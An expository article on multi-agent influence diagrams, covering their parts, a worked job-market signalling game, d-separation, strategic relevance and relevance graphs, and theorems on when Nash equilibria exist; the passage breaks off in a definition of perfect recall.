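# Equilibria in multi-agent influence diagrams when decisions depend on one another: existence, refinement and computation

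## What is a multi-agent influence diagram, and what does it mean to solve one?

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that describes a game. It shows who makes each decision, what each agent knows when deciding, which variables are left to chance, and what each agent cares about. The more familiar picture of a game is the game tree, or extensive form, which lists every possible sequence of moves as a branch. A MAID instead has one node for each variable, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and what each agent observes. It is usually far smaller than the tree, and it shows which decisions an agent can settle by itself and which it can settle only together with others, a distinction that is hard to see in the tree.

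Solving a MAID means finding a way of behaving for every agent such that no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium. Finding one is fairly easy when the decisions can be settled one at a time in some order. It is harder when decisions depend on one another in a circle, and if the circle runs through a single agent's own decisions, there may be no equilibrium of the usual kind.

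Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the influence diagram, a graph of a single decision-maker's problem, in 1984. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended it to several agents. They noted that others had seen this possibility at least fifteen years earlier, but that the idea had then lain dormant. They published a journal version under the same title in 2003. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, report that researchers have since used multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) and their causal variants to study deception and to design safe and fair AI systems.

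### The parts of a diagram

In a small hiring game, a worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The worker chooses whether to get a degree. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and then hires or rejects the worker. Being hired adds 3 to the worker's payoff. Getting a degree lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard-working worker and by 4 for a lazy one. The firm gains 2 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 3 from hiring a lazy one, and gets 0 from rejecting either.

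Games like this go back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job-market signalling. Hammond, Fox and colleagues use one to introduce MAIDs in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). In their version, an AI system makes the firm's choice. The game above has the same graph but different payoffs.

A MAID has three kinds of variable:

- Chance variables, whose values nature sets. Here there is one, the worker's temperament $T$. Diagrams usually show these as circles or ovals.
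- Decision variables, each belonging to an agent who picks its value. Here they are the worker's choice about the degree, $D_W$, and the firm's choice about hiring, $D_F$. These are rectangles.
- Utility variables, also belonging to agents, whose values are payoffs. Here they are $U_W$ for the worker and $U_F$ for the firm. These are diamonds.

An arrow's meaning depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance or utility variable means that variable depends on the one the arrow comes from. $U_W$ has arrows from $T$, $D_W$ and $D_F$ because the worker's payoff depends on temperament, degree and job. $U_F$ has arrows only from $T$ and $D_F$ because the degree doesn't directly affect the firm's payoff.

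An arrow into a decision variable is an information edge, which means that the agent knows the value at the other end when it decides. The hiring game has two information edges, $T \to D_W$ and $D_W \to D_F$. The missing arrow from $T$ to $D_F$ is enough to show that the firm doesn't know the worker's temperament. Information edges also represent memory, so an agent that makes two decisions remembers the first when making the second only if there is an arrow from the first to the second.

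The variables with arrows into $V$ are the parents of $V$, written $\mathbf{Pa}_V$, and one combination of values for a decision's parents is a decision context. The arrows may not form a directed cycle. (The cycles that cause trouble later live in a different graph, drawn over the decisions alone.)

A MAID has parameters as well as a graph. For every combination of a variable's parents' values, the parameters specify a probability distribution if it is a chance variable and a number if it is a utility variable. If an agent has several utility variables, its total payoff is their sum. The parameters don't include distributions for decision variables, because the agents choose those. The standard theory assumes that every agent knows the graph and all the parameters.

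### Policies and expected utility

An agent chooses a decision rule $\pi_D(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)$ at a decision $D$, which gives a probability distribution over the available actions for each decision context. The worker's rule consists of the probability $a$ of getting a degree if hard-working and the probability $b$ of getting one if lazy. The firm's rule consists of the probability $q$ of hiring somebody with a degree and the probability $r$ of hiring somebody without one. A rule is pure if all its probabilities are 0 or 1.

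A behavioural policy consists of one decision rule for each of an agent's decisions, with an independent random draw at each decision. With a mixed policy, the agent makes a single random draw among its deterministic policies before play begins, then follows the one it drew.

In the hiring game, each agent has only one decision, so the difference between mixed and behavioural policies hardly matters. It can matter when an agent forgets its earlier actions. Suppose a lone agent sets a switch in one room and then a switch in another, where it no longer remembers what it did in the first. It earns 2 if both switches are up, 1 if both are down and 0 if they differ. With a mixed policy, it can toss one coin at the start and put both switches up on heads and both down on tails. No behavioural policy produces that distribution. If the agent tosses a separate coin in each room, the switches differ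 half the time. If an agent remembers all its earlier observations and actions (perfect recall), a behavioural policy can reproduce the result of any mixed one.

Once every decision has a rule, nothing in the diagram remains open. It has become a Bayesian network, that is, a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution given its parents. The probability of any complete outcome is a product with one factor per variable. Writing $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for the profile of everybody's policies, $\boldsymbol{D}$ for the set of decision variables, and $\boldsymbol{x}$, $\boldsymbol{d}$ and $\boldsymbol{u}$ for the values of the chance, decision and utility variables,

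$$\Pr{}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\boldsymbol{x},\boldsymbol{d},\boldsymbol{u}) = \prod_{D \in \boldsymbol{D}} \pi_D(d \,|\, \mathbf{pa}_D) \; \prod_{V \notin \boldsymbol{D}} \Pr(v \,|\, \mathbf{pa}_V).$$

This factorisation makes the diagram compact. A table of joint probabilities over $n$ two-valued variables needs $2^n - 1$ numbers. Fox and colleagues note that the factorised form needs only the sum of $2^{|\mathbf{Pa}_V|}$ over the variables, which is small as long as no variable has many parents. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games (2011)* describes the relationship between a MAID and a certain type of game tree as similar to that between a Bayesian network and a joint distribution.

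An agent's expected utility is the expected sum of its utility variables under that distribution:

$$EU^i(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \sum_{U \in \boldsymbol{U}^i} \sum_{u} \Pr{}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(U = u)\, u.$$

For the hiring game this gives

$$EU^W = \tfrac12\big[a(3q-1) + (1-a)3r\big] + \tfrac12\big[b(3q-4) + (1-b)3r\big],$$

$$EU^F = \tfrac12\big[(2a-3b)\,q + (2(1-a)-3(1-b))\,r\big].$$

In the worker's formula, the first bracket covers the hard-working case and the second covers the lazy one. In the firm's formula, the coefficient of $q$ weighs hard-working degree-holders against lazy ones, and the coefficient of $r$ does the same for applicants without a degree.

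### Nash equilibrium

A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\sigma^i$ that the agent could adopt,

$$EU^i(\pi^i, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}) \geq EU^i(\sigma^i, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everybody else.

A Nash equilibrium requires that no agent can gain by switching to another whole policy. *Networks of Influence Diagrams (2014)* also describes solving a MAID as computing an equilibrium profile, but it uses a weaker condition, that each decision rule is the best one given all the other rules. Suppose the agent with the two switches puts both down. Changing either switch alone would cut its payoff from 1 to 0, so the profile meets the weaker condition. But changing both would raise the payoff to 2, so the profile isn't a Nash equilibrium. Koller and Milch use the stronger condition,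 as do Fox and colleagues.

In the hiring game each agent has four deterministic policies. Here are the expected utilities for all sixteen combinations, the worker's first.

| The worker gets a degree | Firm hires everybody | Firm hires only degree-holders | Firm hires only those without | Firm hires nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | −2.5, 0 | −2.5, 0 |
| only if hard-working | 2.5, −0.5 | **1, 1** | 1, −1.5 | −0.5, 0 |
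| only if lazy | 1, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, 1 | −2, 0 |
| never | 3, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 3, −0.5 | **0, 0** |

The two cells in bold are the equilibria in deterministic policies.

In one of them, the hard-working get degrees, the lazy don't, and the firm hires everyone with a degree and no one else. A hard worker's utility would fall from 3 − 1 = 2 to 0 if they skipped the degree, and a lazy worker's would fall from 0 to 3 − 4 = −1 if they got one. The firm knows that applicants with degrees are hard-working and gains 2 by hiring one. It knows that applicants without degrees are lazy and would lose 3 by hiring one. Neither agent can gain by deviating, and each has an expected utility of 1.

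In the other equilibrium, nobody gets a degree and the firm rejects everybody. Getting a degree would lower the worker's payoff by 1 or 4 and bring no job. An applicant without a degree is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, so hiring one would give the firm ½ · 2 − ½ · 3 = −½, and rejection is better. The firm's payoff doesn't depend on how it would treat applicants with degrees, because there are none. But the equilibrium requires the firm to reject them, since hard-working workers would get degrees if that led to a job.

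Allowing the agents to randomise adds little. A lazy worker gets at most −1 with a degree and at least 0 without, so $b = 0$ in every equilibrium. The coefficient of $r$ in the firm's expected utility is then negative whatever $a$ is, so $r = 0$. If $a > 0$, the firm strictly prefers to hire degree-holders, so $q = 1$. A hard-working worker then does strictly better with a degree, so $a = 1$. If $a = 0$, the firm is indifferent about $q$, and the worker is willing to go without a degree as long as $3q - 1 \leq 0$. The only equilibria are therefore the first one and a family in which nobody gets a degree, the firm rejects everybody without one, and it would hire a degree-holder with probability at most 1/3. Both agents get 1 in the first equilibrium and 0 throughout the family, but the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

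### Reading independence from the graph

Whether one decision depends on another agent's policy is a question about probabilistic independence. We can answer such questions mechanically from the arrows alone, using a test from the theory of Bayesian networks called d-separation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version needed for MAIDs.

Suppose one already knows the values of some set of variables $\boldsymbol{Y}$. A path between two other variables is any route along the arrows, in either direction, that visits no variable twice. The set $\boldsymbol{Y}$ blocks the path if the path contains

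- a chain $A \to B \to C$ or a fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$ whose middle variable $B$ is in $\boldsymbol{Y}$, or
- a collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$ where neither $B$ nor any variable downstream of $B$ is in $\boldsymbol{Y}$.

If $\boldsymbol{Y}$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $\boldsymbol{Y}$ for any parameters and any policies. If some path stays open, the two variables are dependent given $\boldsymbol{Y}$ under at least one choice of probabilities for the graph, but they may be independent under others.

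The hiring game contains all three patterns. The chain is $T \to D_W \to D_F$. In the first equilibrium, temperament and hiring are dependent, but only through the degree. Among applicants with degrees, learning that the firm hired someone gives no further information about that person's temperament. This is because knowing $D_W$ blocks the chain, and every other path between $T$ and $D_F$ is blocked by an unobserved payoff variable that is a collider on the path.

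The path $D_W \leftarrow T \to U_F$ is a fork. The degree carries information about the firm's payoff partly because temperament influences both. Knowing $T$ blocks this path, but $D_W \to D_F \to U_F$ stays open, because the degree affects whether the firm hires. Once $D_F$ is also known, the degree gives no further information about the firm's payoff.

Colliders behave the other way round, because observing a common effect can make its causes dependent. In $T \to U_W \leftarrow D_F$, suppose that the worker has a degree and that both agents randomise enough for every outcome to be possible. Given the degree, temperament and hiring are independent. A worker with a degree can get a payoff of −1 in two ways: by being hard-working and rejected (0 − 1), or by being lazy and hired (3 − 4). Anyone who knows that the payoff was −1 and then learns that the firm hired the worker can therefore conclude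 that the worker is lazy.

### From diagram to game tree

Any MAID converts into a game tree. The procedure, which Hammond and colleagues spell out in full on the basis of Koller and Milch's, goes like this:

1. Put the chance and decision variables in an order in which each comes after its parents.
2. Build a tree that branches on each variable in turn, so that every node has a label recording the values chosen on the way to it.
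3. Give each branch at a chance node its probability, conditional on the label.
4. Group an agent's nodes for the same decision into one information set (a set of nodes that the agent cannot tell apart) whenever their labels agree on that decision's parents.
5. At each leaf, add up each agent's utilities.

The hiring game's tree starts with nature's choice of temperament, followed by two nodes for the worker, four for the firm and eight leaves. The firm's four nodes fall into two information sets, one where the worker has a degree and one where the worker doesn't. Each information set corresponds to one decision context, so a behavioural policy in the diagram is also a strategy in the tree. Koller and Milch show that the payoffs are the same in both, so the equilibria are the same too.

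The game tree can be much larger than the diagram, because a node of the tree stands for a variable in one particular history, while a node of the diagram stands for that variable in all histories. Twenty two-valued variables therefore give a tree with about a million leaves. Leaving out the chance variables that no agent ever observes, and averaging over them in the payoffs, can make the tree smaller, but it still grows exponentially in the number of remaining variables.

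Koller and Milch's example is a road under construction, with $n$ agents who each own a plot along it. When the road reaches a plot, its owner decides what to build. The owner knows one private fact about the plot and can see the two nearest buildings to the north, so each decision has at most three parents and the diagram grows in proportion to $n$. The game tree branches on all $n$ private facts and all $n$ decisions. If each has three possible values, the tree has $3^{2n}$ leaves, which is 6,561 for four agents and $3^{68}$ for thirty-four. A payoff matrix that lists policies, as in the hiring game, is even larger. An owner who observes three three-valued variables faces 27 contexts and so has $3^{27}$ deterministic policies, more than seven trillion.

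Koller and Milch point out, however, that a plain MAID can be exponentially larger than the game tree when the game is asymmetric, meaning that the available moves depend on what happened earlier. For example, suppose a game has up to twenty turns, and at each turn the player to move either stops the game or lets it continue. Everyone sees all earlier moves. The tree is a single line of twenty decision nodes with twenty-one leaves. In a plain MAID, the last decision has nineteen parents, and its decision rule needs an entry for each of the 524,288 combinations of their values, even though the last player gets to move after only one of them, in which everyone continued. The MAID is this large because it stores a full table for every variable. Hammond and colleagues note that if each variable's distribution is instead stored as a small tree, with branches only for the cases that can arise,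 a MAID needs at most as much space as the game tree.

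## When does one decision depend on another agent's policy?

To choose the best rule at one decision, an agent may need to know which rule is in use at another. When this happens, Koller and Milch call the second decision strategically relevant to the first. A test on the diagram's arrows finds every decision that could be relevant, without using the game's probabilities or utilities.

### Strategic relevance

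Take two decisions $A$ and $B$, which may belong to different agents or to the same one. A decision rule at $A$ is optimal for a policy profile $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ if no other rule at $A$ would give the agent a higher expected utility while all the other rules in $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ stay as they are. Decision $A$ relies on $B$ if there are two profiles $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}'$ and a rule $\delta$ at $A$ such that

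- $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}'$ differ only in the rule at $B$,
- $\delta$ is optimal for $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and
- $\delta$ is not optimal for $\boldsymbol{\pi}'$, and neither is any rule that agrees with $\delta$ in every decision context with positive probability under $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

Without the second half of the last condition, the definition would find dependence where there is none. Suppose the firm in the hiring game could see the worker's temperament as well as the degree. It would hire the hard-working and reject the lazy, and it would not need to know who tends to get degrees. Now let $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ be a profile in which nobody gets a degree, and let $\delta$ be the rule "hire hard-working applicants without degrees and reject everyone else". This rule is optimal for $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, because there are no hard-working applicants with degrees for it to reject.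 If the hard-working start getting degrees, $\delta$ is no longer optimal, so without the extra clause the firm's decision would count as relying on the worker's. The clause prevents this, because the rule "hire hard-working applicants and reject everyone else" treats applicants without degrees exactly as $\delta$ does and is optimal for both profiles.

Published versions of the definition differ. The symposium version of Koller and Milch's paper omits the clause, but their conference paper of the same year includes it, as Crowley (2004) notes in *Putting MAIDs in Context*. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) also omits it. Hammond and colleagues include the clause in their 2021 and 2023 papers, but with $\boldsymbol{\pi}'$ where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ should be. In that form it has no effect, because two rules that agree in every context with positive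 probability under $\boldsymbol{\pi}'$ give the same expected utility under $\boldsymbol{\pi}'$ anyway.

Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, avoid the problem by considering only profiles that give every action positive probability in every context. If two such profiles differ only at decisions that $A$ doesn't rely on, the same decision rules at $A$ are optimal for both. This holds however many decisions change at once, so it is enough to check relevance one pair of decisions at a time.

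### The graphical test

An agent can optimise a decision rule one context at a time. In context $\mathbf{pa}_A$, agent $i$ should choose an action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{U \in \boldsymbol{U}^i \cap \mathbf{Desc}_A} \mathbb{E}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\,U \mid a, \mathbf{pa}_A\right],$$

where $\mathbf{Desc}_A$ is the set of variables downstream of $A$. The agent's other utility variables drop out because nothing it does at $A$ can change them. So the rule at $B$ matters to $A$ only if it can change one of these conditional expectations.

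To find out whether it can, give $B$ an extra parent $\hat{B}$ whose value says which decision rule is in use at $B$. Changing the rule then means changing the value of $\hat{B}$, and d-separation settles whether that could make a difference. Decision $B$ is s-reachable from $A$ if

$$\hat{B} \not\perp \boldsymbol{U}^i \cap \mathbf{Desc}_A \mid A, \mathbf{Pa}_A,$$

that is, if some path from $\hat{B}$ to one of the agent's utility variables downstream of $A$ stays open given $A$ and everything the agent observes there. Unlike d-separation, s-reachability can hold in one direction and fail in the other.

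Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound and complete, in the following sense:

- **Soundness.** If $B$ is not s-reachable from $A$, then $A$ does not rely on $B$, whatever the probabilities and payoffs.
- **Completeness.** If $B$ is s-reachable from $A$, then $A$ relies on $B$ for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs on the same graph.

Completeness doesn't guarantee that $A$ relies on $B$ in a particular game. Suppose the firm gained 1 from hiring a lazy worker instead of losing 3. It would want to hire everybody, whatever the worker's policy. The arrows in the diagram would be the same, so under the test the worker's decision would still count as one that might matter. No test that uses only the graph can do better, because ruling out an s-reachable decision would be a mistake for some choice of numbers.

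Ross Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm, published in 1998, finds all the decisions that are s-reachable from a given one in a single sweep of the graph. Fox and colleagues give the time as $O(|\boldsymbol{V}| + |E|)$, where $|\boldsymbol{V}|$ is the number of variables and $|E|$ the number of arrows. Koller and Milch describe it as linear in the number of nodes, so the time for all decisions together is quadratic. The road game with 34 plots requires 34 sweeps of a graph with about a hundred nodes.

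### Five small diagrams

Koller and Milch illustrate strategic relevance with five small games, in each of which one agent makes decision $D_1$ and another makes $D_2$.

| Game | What the second agent observes | What the payoffs depend on | Does $D_1$ rely on $D_2$? | Does $D_2$ rely on $D_1$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | $D_1$ | both decisions | yes | no |
| "Perfect enough" information | a chance variable that $D_1$ influences | the chance variable and $D_2$ | yes | no |
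| Simultaneous moves | nothing | both decisions | yes | yes |
| Simultaneous moves, first agent indifferent to the second | nothing | $D_1$ alone for the first agent, both for the second | no | yes |
| Card game | $D_1$, but not the card behind it | the card and both decisions | yes | yes |

In an example of perfect information from Hammond and colleagues, two driverless taxis choose, one after the other, between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but each taxi does worse if both stop at the same place. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, which blocks the path $\hat{D}_1 \to D_1 \to U_2$ at $D_1$, so it doesn't need to know the first taxi's policy. The first taxi does need to know the second's policy, because if the second always stops at the expensive hotel, the first should take the cheap one.

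Information is "perfect enough" when an agent can't see a move but can see everything about its effects that matters to the agent. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, Alice may have poisoned her neighbour Bob's tree, which blocks the view from a spot where she might build a patio. Bob can't tell whether she did, but he can see whether the tree is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Once he knows whether the tree is sick, knowing whether Alice poisoned it wouldn't help him predict whether it will die, so he can decide about the doctor without knowing how likely she was to poison it.

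When both agents move at the same time and each agent's payoff depends on both moves, nothing blocks the path in either direction, so each decision relies on the other. But if the second agent's move doesn't affect the first agent's payoff, the first agent can ignore it, and only the second agent needs to predict the other's move.

In the card game, the first agent looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The second agent sees the bet but not the card, then makes its own decision about betting. One might think that seeing the bet would be enough, as it is for the second taxi. But $D_1$ is also a collider on the path

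$$\hat{D}_1 \to D_1 \leftarrow \text{card} \to U_2,$$

and observing a collider opens the path. A bet from somebody who bets only on high cards means something quite different from a bet by somebody who bets on everything, so the second agent has to know the policy behind the bet.

The second player needs to know the first player's policy only because the second player's payoff depends on the hidden card. In a game that Fox and colleagues describe, a taxi decides whether to offer Alice a discount, depending on whether it has made enough journeys to meet a quota. Alice sees the price but not the number of journeys. She can infer something about that number from the price, just as the second player can infer something about the card from the bet. But her payoff depends only on the price and on whether she accepts, so she can decide without knowing the taxi's policy.

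### How the best replies flip in the hiring game

The hiring game has the same pattern as the card game, with the worker's temperament in place of the card and the degree in place of the bet. The path $\hat{D}_W \to D_W \leftarrow T \to U_F$ is open given the degree and the firm's decision, so the worker's decision is s-reachable from the firm's. The path $\hat{D}_F \to D_F \to U_W$ is open because the worker doesn't observe the firm's decision, so the firm's decision is also s-reachable from the worker's. With the numbers in this game, each decision does rely on the other.

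If a proportion $p$ of the applicants with degrees are hard-working, hiring one of them is worth $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ to the firm, so it should hire them when $p$ is above 3/5. The same threshold applies to applicants without degrees. But $p$ depends on the worker's rule. If only the hard-working get degrees, the firm should hire exactly the applicants who have one, which gives it an expected utility of 1. If only the lazy get degrees, the same hiring rule gives it −1.5, and it should instead hire exactly those without degrees. If everybody gets a degree, $p$ is only 1/2, so the firm should reject all applicants with degrees.

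The worker's best reply in turn depends on the firm's rule. A hard-working worker gets $3q - 1$ on average with a degree and $3r$ without one, where $q$ and $r$ are the probabilities that the firm hires a worker with and without a degree. The degree is worthwhile if $q - r > 1/3$. A hard-working worker should therefore get a degree if the firm hires only degree-holders (2 against 0) but not if it hires everybody (2 against 3). A lazy worker never gains from a degree, so the firm's rule matters only when the worker is hard-working, but one such context is enough for the worker's decision to rely on the firm's.

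### The relevance graph and its blocks

The relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow from $B$ to $A$ whenever $A$ relies on $B$. In practice, people draw it with the s-reachability test, so an arrow means that $A$ relies on $B$ for some choice of probabilities and utilities. The hiring game's relevance graph has two nodes with an arrow each way.

A block is a maximal set of decisions in which every decision relies on every other, directly or through a chain of others (in graph theory, a strongly connected component). A decision that isn't on any cycle is a block by itself. The hiring game is a single block of two decisions.

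The tree game has three blocks. After Bob has decided about the doctor, Alice decides whether to build her patio. She can see whether a doctor came, but not the state of the tree.

- Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's. He sees whether the tree is sick, and the patio doesn't affect him.
- Alice's patio decision relies on Bob's. To work out from the doctor's visit how healthy the tree is, she needs to know when Bob would call one.
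- Her poisoning decision relies on both of the others, since poisoning the tree is pointless if Bob will save it or if she won't build.

The arrows run from the doctor to both the patio and the poison, and from the patio to the poison. They form no cycle, even though each agent knows something the other does not.

The road game lies in between. Each owner relies on the owner across the road and the one immediately to the south, because their buildings affect the first owner's payoff and haven't been built yet. No owner relies on the one immediately to the north, because that building is already visible and its owner's private information doesn't affect anybody else's payoff. With six plots there are three blocks, each a pair of plots facing each other, and the arrows between blocks run from south to north. Shrinking every block of a relevance graph to a single point always leaves a graph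 without cycles, which makes it possible to solve a game block by block.

A cycle can also occur among a single agent's decisions. In the game with two switches, the forgetful agent is the only player, and each of its decisions relies on the other.

Published papers differ in which way they draw the arrows. The symposium version of Koller and Milch draws them from the decision that relies to the decision it relies on, and so do Hammond and colleagues in 2021. Milch and Koller explain that the 2003 journal version reversed them so that a decision's parents in the relevance graph would play a similar role to parents in a Bayesian network. Crowley, Fox and colleagues, and Hammond and colleagues in 2023 all use the later direction, from the relevant decision to the one that relies on it. So does *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Usage of "reachable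 from" also differs. In the 2023 paper the relying decision is reachable from the relevant one, while Koller and Milch say the reverse. Reversing every arrow leaves the cycles and blocks unchanged but reverses the order in which to solve the blocks.

### Chance variables, payoffs and the mechanised graph

The best rule at $A$ can also depend on parts of the game that no agent chooses, such as the probability distribution of a chance variable or the table of payoffs at a utility variable. Hammond and colleagues use the same test for these, but attach the extra parent to the chance or utility variable instead of to a decision. They call the general version r-reachability.

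In the hiring game, the proportion of hard-working people is relevant to the firm. If it rose from 50% to 80% and nobody got a degree, hiring an applicant would be worth $0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.2 \cdot 3 = 1$ to the firm instead of −½. The proportion isn't relevant to the worker, who already knows his or her own temperament, so it doesn't appear in the comparison between $3q - 1$ and $3r$. Each side's payoffs are relevant only to its own rule.

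The mechanised graph collects all this in one picture. Every variable in the diagram gets an extra parent, its mechanism, which holds the decision rule if the variable is a decision and the distribution or payoff table otherwise. Arrows between mechanisms show which of them matter to each decision rule. For the hiring game, write $\Pi_W$ and $\Pi_F$ for the two decision rules, and $\Theta_T$, $\Theta_{U_W}$ and $\Theta_{U_F}$ for the other three mechanisms. Then the arrows are

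- $\Pi_F \to \Pi_W$ and $\Theta_{U_W} \to \Pi_W$ into the worker's rule, and
- $\Pi_W \to \Pi_F$, $\Theta_T \to \Pi_F$ and $\Theta_{U_F} \to \Pi_F$ into the firm's.

The relevance graph is the part of the mechanised graph that contains only the decision rules and the arrows between them. The mechanised graph can have a directed cycle, as it does here, even though a MAID never does.

A missing arrow rules out only direct dependence, which is dependence when all the other rules are held fixed. For example, there is no arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule. But if the firm gained 1 from hiring a lazy worker, it would hire applicants without degrees, and a hard-working worker would then stop getting a degree too. The change in payoffs affects the worker's rule along the path $\Theta_{U_F} \to \Pi_F \to \Pi_W$.

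Which arrows belong in the graph also depends on what one assumes about the agents. Strategic relevance, through its clause about zero probabilities, assumes that they choose sensibly even in contexts that never arise. Hammond and colleagues also consider agents who only play best responses, and who may therefore do anything in a context that never arises. Which contexts have positive probability matters for these agents, so the graph needs more arrows. For example, the proportion of hard-working people becomes relevant to the worker, because if everybody were hard-working, all rules for the lazy case would be equally good. The test for this kind of relevance has a second part, which checks whether the mechanism is connected to what the agent observes at $A$.

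### A cycle in the graph is not a process that goes round in circles

If two decisions are in the same block, an agent can't finalise the rule at one without knowing the rule at the other. The usual remedy, which *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also suggests, is to look for the rules together. If the agents instead kept changing their policies in response to each other, the process would sometimes never end, but the graph doesn't show when this would happen.

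Milch and Koller describe a film star and a robot fan who choose between two restaurants at the same time. The robot wants to eat where the star does, and the star wants to avoid the robot. If they take turns revising their choices, the star keeps moving away and the robot keeps following, so they never settle. The only equilibrium is for each to pick a restaurant at random with equal probability.

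Hammond and colleagues describe two security agencies that decide whether to launch cyber-attacks on each other. Again, each decision relies on the other. This game has two equilibria without randomisation, one in which both agencies attack and one in which neither does. The relevance graph is the same as for the star and the robot, and only the payoffs differ.

The hiring game also reaches an equilibrium. Suppose the firm begins by hiring everybody. Nobody then gets a degree, so the firm does better to reject applicants without one, and it is indifferent about applicants with one. If the firm chooses to hire applicants with degrees, the process ends at the equilibrium in which the hard-working get degrees. If it chooses to reject them, the process ends at an equilibrium in which nobody does. The outcome therefore depends on how the firm breaks the tie. In general it may also depend on where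 the agents start and who revises first, and the relevance graph shows none of this.

When the relevance graph has no cycle, the agents eventually stop revising their decision rules in response to one another, as long as each chooses a best action in every context and doesn't switch between equally good rules. The second taxi can choose its best response to each of the first taxi's possible choices and never needs to revise it. The first taxi then chooses its hotel, and neither taxi has a reason to change.

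## When is an equilibrium guaranteed to exist?

Whether a game must have a Nash equilibrium depends on how its agents may randomise and on what they remember. Fox and colleagues collect the known results into three guarantees, all for games with finitely many variables that each take finitely many values:

- Every MAID has an equilibrium in mixed policies.
- A MAID with sufficient recall has an equilibrium in behavioural policies. Sufficient recall means that, for every agent, the relevance graph restricted to that agent's own decisions has no cycle.
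- A MAID with sufficient information has an equilibrium in deterministic policies. Sufficient information means that the relevance graph over all agents' decisions has no cycle.

John Nash's 1950 theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies. Milch and Koller defined sufficient recall and stated, without proof, that it ensures an equilibrium in behavioural policies. Fox and colleagues proved the deterministic case by optimising the decisions one at a time, each after the decisions it relies on.

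The game of the poisoned tree has sufficient information, so it has a deterministic equilibrium. The film star and the robot rely on each other, and their only equilibrium is random. Their game still has sufficient recall, because each of them makes only one decision and so cannot have a cycle among its own decisions. In general, a cycle between agents can rule out a deterministic equilibrium but never a behavioural one, while a cycle among a single agent's decisions can rule out both.

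### Kakutani's theorem and Nash's argument

For each policy profile, consider the set of profiles in which every agent plays a best reply to the original one. An equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set of best replies. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941 gives conditions under which such a point must exist. Let $S$ be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in $\mathbb{R}^n$, and let $F$ assign to each point $x$ of $S$ a subset $F(x)$ of $S$. If

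- every $F(x)$ is non-empty,
- every $F(x)$ is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members, and
- $F$ has a closed graph, meaning that if $x_k \to x$, $y_k \to y$ and each $y_k$ is in $F(x_k)$, then $y$ is in $F(x)$,

then some $x^*$ lies in $F(x^*)$.

Nash's argument checks these conditions for mixed policies:

1. An agent has finitely many deterministic policies, so a mixed policy is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex, and so is the set of profiles.
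2. Write $\mu^i(\dot\pi^i)$ for the probability that agent $i$ follows the deterministic policy $\dot\pi^i$. The agent's expected utility is linear in these probabilities:
$$EU^i(\mu^i, \mu^{-i}) = \sum_{\dot\pi^i} \mu^i(\dot\pi^i)\, EU^i(\dot\pi^i, \mu^{-i}).$$
3. A mixed policy is therefore a best reply exactly when it puts all its probability on deterministic policies that do best against $\mu^{-i}$. There is always at least one of these, so the set of best replies isn't empty. An average of two best replies also puts all its probability on them, so the set is convex.
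4. Expected utility is continuous in everybody's probabilities, so a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit. This gives the closed graph.

Kakutani's theorem then supplies the equilibrium.

The example of the film star and the robot shows why convexity is needed. Let $x$ be the probability that the star goes to the first restaurant, and let $F(x)$ be the set of the star's best replies to the robot's best replies to $x$. If $x$ is above 1/2, the robot goes to the first restaurant and the star should avoid it, so $F(x) = \{0\}$. If $x$ is below 1/2, $F(x) = \{1\}$. If $x$ is exactly 1/2, the robot is indifferent and may randomise evenly, which makes the star indifferent too. So $F(1/2)$ is the interval from 0 to 1, which contains 1/2, and 1/2 is therefore a fixed point. If $F(1/2)$ contained only 0 and 1, it would not be convex and there would be no fixed point.

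Behavioural policies also form a closed, bounded and convex set, and expected utility is still continuous. The difficulty is in the third step, because the probabilities of an agent's own decision rules now multiply each other. Take the forgetful agent with two switches, but let it earn 1 whenever the switches match. If it puts them up with probabilities $p$ and $q$, its expected utility is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

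The agent's expected payoff is linear in $p$ and in $q$ separately, but not jointly. Setting both switches up is optimal, and so is setting both down. But the agent earns only 1/2 at the midpoint of these two policies, $p = q = 1/2$, so its set of best replies isn't convex and Kakutani's theorem no longer applies.

### Perfect and sufficient recall

In a diagram, an agent remembers all its earlier observations and actions (perfect recall) if its decisions have an order $D_1, \dots, D_m$ such that

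$$\mathbf{Pa}_{D_j} \cup \{D_j\} \subseteq \mathbf{Pa}_{D_k} \quad \text{whenever } j < k.$$

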